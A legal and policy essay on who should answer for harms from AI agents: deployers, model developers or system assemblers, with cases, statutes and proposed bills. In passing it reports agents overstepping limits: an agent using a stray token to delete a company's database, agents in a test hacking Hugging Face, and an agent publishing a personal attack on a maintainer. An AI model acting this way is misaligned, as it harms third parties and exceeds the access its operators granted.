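Suppose a company plans to give an agent access to its customers' live records. Requiring a person to confirm every deletion would cost $2,000 a year. Without that step, the agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting the records, which would cost the customers $500,000. The expected loss is therefore $5,000 a year, more than the cost of the step, so a reasonable company would add it. If the company doesn't and the agent deletes the records, the company has been negligent.

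This is the Learned Hand test, named after the American judge who set it out. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes it as a rule that creates liability only when prevention would have cost less than the expected harm.

The result depends on the chance of loss, and the break-even point is 0.4%. At 0.3%, the expected loss is only $1,500, so the company can reasonably skip the step, and the customers bear the whole $500,000 if the deletion happens. The calculation also assumes that the confirmation step always works. The step is still worth buying if the employee who confirms deletions stops half of the bad ones, which prevents $2,500 of expected loss, but not if the employee stops only a third, which prevents about $1,667. In the laboratory, a human approved Ash's disastrous reset twice, so a confirmation step does little good if the person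 confirming doesn't understand the request.

How a company would arrive at the 1% figure is a separate dispute about foreseeability. Even a company that knows the figure may skip the step if it expects most victims to lose in court. As Herbosch points out, a profit-motivated business compares the cost of a precaution with the claims it expects to pay, not with the harm it expects to cause. If customers could prove their case only three times in ten, the company would expect to pay $1,500 a year in claims, less than the $2,000 cost of the step.

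Herbosch thinks AI makes such failures of proof likely, because a victim may be unable to tell whether the harm came from carelessness or from the ordinary imperfection of a good system. He still believes that existing law, with targeted adjustments, can cope. Gervais and Nay are less confident about negligence, and concede that fault-based liability will often be insufficient when systems are opaque and operate at scale.

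### Answering for an agent's conduct

Vicarious liability avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the deployer was careless. It makes a principal answer for wrongs that an agent commits on the principal's behalf. "Agent" here means a legal role, usually held by a person or company. The most familiar form is *respondeat superior*, under which employers answer for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the delivery company pays even if it trained and supervised the driver perfectly.

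Applying the rule to AI would change who pays when a precaution is too expensive. If the confirmation step cost $6,000 a year, the company would not be negligent for leaving it out, but under vicarious liability it might still have to cover the $500,000.

Gervais and Nay argue that an agent's autonomy is a reason to hold the deployer responsible, not to excuse the deployer as people sometimes do. In their view, a principal who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. They suggest that a broad system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model) could define a broad scope of employment. By that reasoning, Dana took on more risk when she told her assistant to recover the $180 than if she had asked it to draft an email.

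The doctrine does not fit software perfectly, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the deployer to the standard that would apply if a human had done the job. A human assistant who disputed a card charge without checking for a refund would have been careless, so Dana should repay the shop.

The scope of employment is harder to settle. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This makes liability depend partly on intention, which the doctrine was supposed to avoid. MJ Rathbun's deployer could say that attacking a maintainer did not serve the project's purpose of contributing code. Shambaugh could answer that the deployer had told the agent to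 blog and to respond to comments without asking, and that it was doing both. Shambaugh's argument seems stronger, but a court might reject it.

If it failed, he could still argue that the deployer was personally careless. Ayres and Balkin note that principals are liable for failing to take due care in training or supervising their agents. He could reasonably start by pointing out that the deployer left the agent running for six days after complaints about it.

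### What courts have decided

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within that period, and did not get the reduction.

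The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports, Schneier and an analysis for California's legislature all attribute the tribunal's summary to Air Canada.

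*Moffatt* shows how simple a case can be when the victim has to deal only with the deployer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal decided the case without knowing who had built it. But this was a small claim defended by an airline employee, and the chatbot only gave a wrong answer. It did not pursue a goal or act on anyone's accounts. The duty of care also came from a commercial relationship, and Shambaugh, for example, had no such relationship with MJ Rathbun's deployer.

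In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries shown with its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the summaries and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defenses and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling goes further than *Moffatt* in one respect, because the summaries reworked material from other people's websites, for which search engines had usually avoided responsibility. But it doesn't help with dividing responsibility, because Google supplied both the AI and the search service.

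*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, involves more than one company. Derek Mobley applied for over a hundred jobs with employers that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was hired for none. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let the case go ahead on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which could make Workday their agent and directly liable. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

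The Workday case supports the claim that existing law can handle AI, but not that the deployer is the one who answers. The employers deployed the AI, but the judge applied ordinary agency principles to the supplier.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has put part of the deployer view into a statute, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025). When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and calls the prohibition narrow.

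It is narrow partly because the defense had never worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, found no defendant who had used it successfully and emphasized that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the draft as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

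That last provision matters most for composite systems. Suppose a car rental firm sued over the PocketOS outage and California law applied. AB 316 would stop PocketOS and Anthropic from blaming the agent's autonomy, because PocketOS had used an AI system and Anthropic had developed one. But PocketOS could still blame Railway's token, Railway could blame the way PocketOS stored it, and both could blame Cursor's guardrails. As worded, the ban may not even cover Railway, which supplied an interface in this incident, not an AI system.

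Defenders of the deployer view can reply that ordinary accident law already works this way. Courts routinely compare the fault of several defendants, and a victim does not have to trace the supply chain before suing. The rental firm can sue PocketOS, the company it paid, and PocketOS can then try to recover from its suppliers. Ayres and Balkin similarly say that each company's duty depends on its role in producing the system.

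This reply is convincing about where a lawsuit should start, but less so about who should ultimately bear the loss. Ayres and Balkin don't say how to weigh one role against another, and their discussion of copyright imagines a single company that develops and trains the model. Gervais and Nay list developers, deployers, integrators and users, and say that each one's responsibility should depend on what it controls. By that standard, all four companies in the PocketOS case would share responsibility.

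Herbosch's principle is more useful because it ties a user's accountability to their ability to make an informed decision. A doctor who relies on an AI tool while knowing its error rate should answer for the result. A passenger in a self-driving car knows much less about the risks and should answer for less. Even if PocketOS didn't know how powerful its token was, it is a software company and was better able to find out than Dana, who only left a default timer on. The deployer view is therefore most persuasive for businesses that understand what they are running, and least persuasive for people who have assembled an agent more or less by accident.

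### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration also favors existing law, as an alternative to new regulation. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, put the tool argument most directly at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports the remark and adds that Ferguson criticized companies for describing agents in human terms, which he saw as a way to avoid liability.

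His comparison fits an agent that does what its deployer asked. It is less helpful when an agent does something nobody asked for, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted a database, and these cases cause most of the difficulty.

Ferguson's position has been fairly consistent. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, objecting to punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose product. As chairman, he had the order withdrawn. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency would use its existing powers against AI-related fraud and deception. By the end of September, according to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI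 models. Investigating OpenAI is compatible with holding the deployer accountable, because OpenAI was running its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

Ferguson's remark suggests that the user is liable, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also prefers lawsuits, suggests that the builder is. He told Congress that safety depends on making sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report in which legal experts said it was uncertain whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be to blame. The administration agrees that existing law is enough but has not settled what that law requires.

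Not all Republicans agree even on that. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley called for new rules, putting him at odds with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would put more liability on developers.

### Hacking laws and the missing intention

The clearest gap in existing law concerns computer break-ins. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that neither civil nor criminal hacking laws are well equipped for autonomous agents, although he does not see them as independent of their creators.

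OpenAI meant its agents to take a cybersecurity test. If it did not mean them to attack Hugging Face, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the access. In the report that Stanciuc summarizes, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

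A lawsuit filed on September 29 is now testing the problem under state law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is not asking for money but wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

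Ayres and Balkin would close the gap by presuming that the program intended the foreseeable results of what it did, or by asking whether the company had acted reasonably. That could work for compensation, but it is much harder to accept for crimes, because it would allow a conviction for deliberate hacking on proof of carelessness. Both of their worked examples, defamation and copyright, concern civil liability.

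Gervais and Nay reject attributing criminal intent to the AI system because, they argue, nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. They look instead at the decision to deploy it. A company acts recklessly if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway, and deliberately avoiding tests that would have revealed the risk is no defense. Recklessness seems a fairer basis for blame, but it doesn't satisfy a statute that requires intentional access. They also propose a new offense of endangering people by deploying a badly controlled system, which would need legislation.

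Defenders can also say that the victim of a break-in needs compensation more than a conviction, and that negligence law provides it without proof of intent. This is partly right, but the general duty of care that Ayres and Balkin cite applies to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and American courts are more reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. Moffatt could rely on being a customer, but if a stranger's agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may need another basis for its claim.

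### Deployers who are missing or cannot pay

A rule that the deployer pays is little use to someone who can't find the deployer. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has dealt with nonhuman entities for two thousand years, from Roman associations to modern corporations, by working through human officeholders who can be located, questioned and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position, as with MJ Rathbun.

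Defenders of this view can reply that the deployer can be the right person to hold liable even if he can't be found, just as a hit-and-run driver is liable even if he gets away. American courts allow lawsuits against unnamed defendants and can order companies to hand over account records, so an anonymous deployer may be easier to identify than he thinks. GitHub and several model companies presumably had some record of MJ Rathbun's account holder. But getting those records takes time and money, and Shambaugh would have had to spend both before learning whether the deployer could pay him anything.

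Deployers who can't pay for the harm they cause also have less incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, a company could prevent a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss for $2,000 a year. If the company's total assets are worth $100,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected cost from skipping the step is only $1,000, and it saves money by doing so. With these figures, any deployer worth less than $200,000 has a financial reason to skip the step, even if victims always identify it and win in court. Many individuals and small businesses that run agents are worth less than that.

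Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds, or liability for the wider enterprise. Compulsory insurance has a precedent in driving, and an insurer that charged more for agents without a confirmation step would restore some of the lost incentive. But a legislature would have to make insurance or a compensation fund compulsory. Ayres and Balkin stay closer to existing law, since they would also let victims sue whoever designed the program or hosted it for others to use. Victims would then have a better chance of being paid, but the money would come from someone other than the deployer.

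## The view that the model developer should answer

The company that trained the model can usually pay for the harm, which many deployers can't. A stronger argument for holding the developer liable is that it knows more about the model than anyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful AI, makes this case in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). It argues that frontier developers, the few companies with the most powerful general-purpose models, have exclusive control over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. Dana can open her assistant's memory file, but she can't find out what behavior the model's training rewarded or which tests it failed. The institute adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the model.

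The model also supplies much of the capacity to pursue a goal. Dana's timer and memory file would be harmless if attached to a program that only sorted mail. When the agent at PocketOS encountered a mismatched credential, the model generated the plan to look for another one. Anthropic could make that response less likely in every product that uses the model, while PocketOS could only protect its own systems.

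Developers can spread the cost of accidents too. Suppose a million businesses use a model, and each year it causes 20 accidents that cost $500,000 each. Any one business would struggle with a $500,000 bill, but the developer could cover the whole $10 million by charging every customer another $10 a year.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, finds this partly persuasive. His draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), includes a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of AI regulations. But in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he asks whether users, including small businesses with little technical expertise, should bear all the risk.

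### Three kinds of defect

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. It recognizes three kinds of defect. A kettle with a cracked handle, for example, has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design. If every kettle in the range lacks an automatic shutoff, the design may be defective. A kettle has a warning defect if its maker doesn't warn that the base gets dangerously hot.

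Manufacturing defects are hard to find in a model because every copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces) is normally identical. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) concedes that the line between manufacturing and design does not fit AI neatly, but argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This classification matters because a manufacturer is generally liable for manufacturing defects no matter how careful it was.

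Suppose a developer wanted its model to stop and ask when it lacked permission, but some training exercises gave full reward for finishing the task by any route. If the model later used a stray access token to get past an obstacle, that might be a manufacturing defect under Herbosch's approach. The limits of this approach are unclear, though. No developer wants its model to delete a customer's database, so almost any harmful behavior could count as a departure from the intended design.

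The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a developer would have trouble arguing that nobody designed them. The victim would normally have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design.

For a model that persists too much, the alternative might be a model that asks for instructions when it is blocked. This seems feasible, since the agents in *Agents of Chaos* often asked for instructions, but a model that asks too often is less useful, and a court would have to weigh that. In the case of Dana's forty emails, the easiest fix is a line in the scaffold that limits reminders to one a week, but the model developer may not have written the scaffold. If the only reasonable alternative is a change to somebody else's software, a design claim against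 the model developer should fail.

A warning claim would depend on what the developer knew or should have known. If its tests had shown that the model sometimes uses credentials it comes across, the developer could have told customers to keep tokens out of reach and require approval for deletions. That warning might have helped PocketOS, but it would have done less for the car rental firms, which never chose the model and had no reason to read its documentation. Warnings also give developers an easy way to shift responsibility, because a customer who ignores a clear one looks careless.

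### Weil's case for strict liability

Even with these rules, a victim has to prove that something was wrong with the model. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes removing that burden for frontier AI by treating its development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. Such activities are uncommon and create large risks for others even when people are careful. People who engage in them must pay for the injuries they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions.

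Weil compares blasting with the development of frontier models, which is uncommon because only a few companies do it, even though many people use AI. The harder part of the test is whether careful development still leaves a large risk. The answer probably differs between a model that writes refund demands and one that can break into computer networks.

Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. Even under strict liability, a developer, like a deployer with few assets, has little financial reason to worry about the part of the loss that nobody could collect. Weil also wants to address this problem. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies two main gaps in current law: it requires provable negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. The limit on punitive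 damages matters because of these uncollectable losses.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion, their expected payment is only $1 million, and the other $99 million is uninsurable risk.

Weil proposes making the developer pay for that risk when something smaller goes wrong. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes this as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Suppose the same model has a 1% chance of causing a contained incident that does $5 million in damage and reveals the larger danger. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion for that incident would add $99 million to the developer's expected costs, giving the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe as well.

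The arithmetic is correct, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. A tenfold error in that estimate would produce a tenfold error in the damages. If the real chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the right award would be about $1 billion. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they would be 1,980 times. The Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, which might help Weil, but an award this large would still face a serious constitutional challenge.

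The proposal also depends on near misses that reveal a danger in the model. The attack on Hugging Face is a fairly good candidate, because OpenAI ran the whole experiment and the agents' behavior could have done far more damage elsewhere. PocketOS is more doubtful, because a model that uses a stray token to delete booking records might do much worse damage in a hospital, but only if somebody gave it access to the hospital's systems. In a composite system, part of the uninsurable risk comes from choices the model developer doesn't make.

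Weil doesn't place all responsibility on model companies. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Liability for AI Harms*, covers how model creators, application developers and users should share it. In October 2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) called for three reforms to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

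### Five proposals

Five recent proposals would make developers liable, and none had become law by early December 2026. Two are bills from US senators, one is a draft from a member of the House of Representatives, and two are model bills for state legislatures.

The AI LEAD Act is the oldest and broadest of the bills. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it on September 29, 2025, with Josh Hawley as cosponsor, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025). The bill would let victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, and for selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. The last would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care.

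Its list of harms includes financial and reputational injury, which would help PocketOS's customers and Shambaugh. Victims could sometimes rely on circumstantial evidence without identifying a specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. This would help someone who can't inspect the model.

Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers only hacking. He and Senator Chris Murphy announced it on October 1, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have introduced it. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes how it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent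 that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

This would do much to close the gap in hacking law, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that a human intended the break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that agents in a cybersecurity test might be able to hack, so the argument would be about its safeguards. But the criminal half of the bill is harder to defend than the civil half, because "should have known" is a test of carelessness and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

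Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) as a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties include people like Shambaugh, who had no contract with any model company. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes the bill the strictest of the congressional proposals.

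The Future of Life Institute published its two model bills on July 24, 2026. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective, such as how well it was tested and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. A stop button that nobody could use in practice would not clear the developer. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

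The second bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), or ARCH Act, is closer to Weil's approach. It would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability for catastrophes. These include at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The act would apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run. It would exempt companies that wrap a model in other software or connect several models, though other laws would still apply to them.

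| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers of AI systems; some deployers | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Reasonable care for design and warnings; strict liability for dangerous defects |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking | Knowledge for operators; inadequate safeguards for developers that should have known |
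| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm from their AI agents | Liability despite reasonable care |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective model | Proof of a defect under state law |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers only | Catastrophic harm | Strict liability |

The ARCH Act would not have covered the losses in the MJ Rathbun, PocketOS or laboratory cases, because they were all far below its thresholds. The AI LEAD Act is much broader, and its definition of a developer includes people who write or substantially modify an AI system, even for personal use. In the PocketOS case, both Cursor and Anthropic would therefore be developers.

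The congressional bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its session ends in January 2027, although a separate draft from Senator Blackburn's office reuses the AI LEAD Act's section headings. A state that adopts one of the institute's bills may face a federal challenge. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an executive order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

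### MJ Rathbun and the "substantial alteration" clause

Under the institute's product bill, a developer stops being the manufacturer only if someone else has made a "substantial alteration" to the model. The alteration must change the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. It must also be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to count legally. The developer has to prove both points.

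Changes such as prompting, retrieval (adding outside documents to the prompt), routine fine-tuning and ordinary configuration never qualify. A developer also cannot rely on a modification if it should have known that releasing the model would make that modification possible.

If this had been the law when MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, the company whose model wrote the post would probably have begun its defense by pointing to the combative instructions in SOUL.md. But the scaffold supplies that file to the model as part of its prompt, so the file would not have counted as a substantial alteration. Whether the deployer or the agent wrote the worst lines would have affected how much blame the deployer deserved, but the developer would have been the manufacturer either way.

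The company's better argument is about the rest of the setup. The clause doesn't mention memory, timers or tools, and the agent could not have published anything without them. But adding these didn't change the model itself, so a court might find that nobody had altered it. The company would also have to show that this use was unforeseeable, which would be difficult in February 2026, when people were already connecting models to OpenClaw.

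Shambaugh would then have to show which model wrote the post, because the deployer had switched among several companies' models. The bill's record-keeping rule might help, since a company that kept its logs could search them for the text.

The evidence of a defect is mixed. A few lines of plain English, with no tricks to bypass safety training, may have been enough to make an ordinary model write a personal attack. But the deployer could have stopped the agent at any time, which makes it harder to argue that the model escaped human control. Even if Shambaugh proved a defect, the bill lets each state's law decide which harms count, and product liability traditionally covers injury and property damage, not harm to reputation.

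The AI LEAD Act would give Shambaugh a clearer claim for reputational harm, but under it, who wrote SOUL.md would matter more. The Act's equivalent clause covers a *deliberate* change by the deployer that alters the product's purpose, function or use and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. Lines the agent added by itself would probably not qualify.

The institute's clause is therefore less drastic than it looks. It stops a developer from leaving the case just because a customer wrote a bad prompt. That is reasonable, since prompting is the normal way to use a model. The clause is harder to defend when the prompt is malicious. If the deployer had told the agent to ruin anyone who rejected its code, the developer would still count as the manufacturer and would have to defend itself by disputing that the model was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

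### A general-purpose part with somebody else's fault

A model company sells the same model to a hospital, a game studio and a car rental software firm, and it can't test every combination of tools these customers might connect to it. Suppliers of general-purpose components have long made this argument, and American law gives them some protection. Representative Trahan's own earlier bill, *The Frontier Act* (2026), makes a similar concession. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute".

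Defenders of developer liability can reply that some of a model's tendencies persist from one system to another. A developer can test what its model does when it is denied access and finds a credential within reach, without knowing anything about Railway. This reply is good for the agent's search for a credential but weaker for Dana's reminders, where the trouble came from the timer and the missing stopping rule.

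The PocketOS case also shows that someone other than the model developer may be able to take the best precaution. Railway's new undo period protects customers from careless employees and thieves as well as AI agents. PocketOS could have kept a recent, separate backup. If Anthropic had to pay for all the losses, both companies would have less reason to take such precautions.

The AI LEAD Act is vulnerable to this objection. If a rental firm sued PocketOS and Anthropic under it, the court would have to dismiss PocketOS on request as long as Anthropic was in the case and could pay. The exceptions cover deployers that substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and leaving a token in a file is probably neither. The firm might still have a negligence claim under state law, but one of the careless parties would be dismissed from the federal claim. The institute's product bill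 handles this better by keeping deployers in the case.

### Models that anyone can download

Some models have public weights, including Kimi K2.5, which ran most of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't watch how they use it, cut off a dangerous user or recall a faulty version. If the model is free, the developer also can't raise its price to cover the cost of accidents.

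The institute argues that the developer should answer for the decision to release the weights. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from the model or its descendants. The product bill has no such time limit, and the substantial alteration clause would rarely help an open-weight developer. People in the field know that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, so a developer should know that publishing the weights makes this possible.

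This is consistent, but it could make publishing the weights of a powerful model very risky for any company with assets to lose. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defenses and transparency. Large enough liability could have the same effect as a ban.

It might also miss some important developers. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, and an American victim could struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an American representative to receive lawsuits. If the developer still couldn't be held accountable, the deployer could be liable in its place.

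Closed models are easier to monitor, though a customer can still split the work among several companies, as MJ Rathbun's deployer did. A rule that relies on developers to monitor their customers would have worked only partly in that case.

### Whether liability would slow useful work

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, fears that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. He also thinks it is too early to rely on existing accident law while the norms of AI are still forming. Frazier favors a federal moratorium on state rules, which *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place.

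The concern about small developers applies more to the AI LEAD Act than to the institute's bills. The institute's bills target companies that train the largest models, and the ARCH Act exempts most others. The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, so a hobbyist who writes a scaffold could face a federal lawsuit as a developer.

Large companies may also hold back useful products because of what Herbosch calls benefit externalization. Suppose a new agent would bring the public $10 million in benefits and cause $3 million in accidents, but its developer could earn only $2 million from it. If the developer had to pay for every accident, it would lose $1 million and cancel a product that was worth having. Weil replies that the opposite mistake is the main problem now. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he argues that the central policy problem of frontier AI is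 that training and deploying it creates risks for other people, and that liability addresses this problem directly. We can't tell from either argument how large the two effects are, and the answer probably differs between a coding assistant and a system that can attack networks.

Some legislators would protect developers instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a February bill, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These harms include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in property damage, so the bill would excuse developers in many of the disasters for which the ARCH Act would make them pay. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports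 state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The case for such a trade is that companies may be more open about problems if their disclosures can't lead to lawsuits. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot" approach and compares it with liability and with no-fault compensation funds. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues agree that many AI laboratories disclose too little, but they want better safety documentation partly so that courts can establish liability.

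The Illinois bill calls for disclosure, but a published protocol wouldn't compensate anyone, and a merely careless developer would pay nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone is also unlikely to make companies bear the costs of their risks, because a company that can't be sued has little reason to buy it.

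## The view that whoever assembles the parts should answer

A model developer can test its model, but it can't easily test the model together with somebody else's timer, memory file and mail account. Whoever joins these parts can test them together. The main reason for holding the assembler responsible is that if each part was harmless and only the combination was dangerous, whoever combined them created the danger.

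No part of Dana's assistant would have sent forty reminders on its own. A company selling the whole assistant could have run it for a few days with a test inbox that sent no replies, and counted the emails. The mail service's provider had no reason to run such a test, because it didn't know about the timer.

Checking the combination also costs the assembler less than it would cost the supplier of a part. If 50,000 developers connected their software to a mail service, and reviewing each design cost the service $200, it would spend $10 million, mostly on harmless products that it didn't make and doesn't understand very well. Each developer already understands its own product.

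### The component-parts doctrine

American courts have dealt with this problem in factory cases. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court considered an accident at a plant that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied the metal presses. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that shut down the line if anything broke it. But the layout of the line put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain off. McArthur Davis was reaching into the press to remove a piece of scrap when a colleague restarted the line from the main control panel, and the press crushed his hand.

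Davis's own expert said he was criticizing the line, not the press by itself. Another supplier, Orii, had drawn the layout to the factory owner's specifications, and Orii settled with Davis. The federal appeals court hearing Davis's claim against Komatsu asked the Tennessee court what state law required of a company that supplied only a component.

The Tennessee court adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which belongs to the same series as the *Restatement* on agency law. Under section 5, a component's seller is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

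- the component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm;
- the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

Otherwise the victim has to seek compensation from whoever was responsible for the finished product. The official commentary explains that broader liability would force suppliers to scrutinize products they had no role in developing. A supplier participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part specially for the product or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the customer's specifications isn't enough, nor is technical advice alone.

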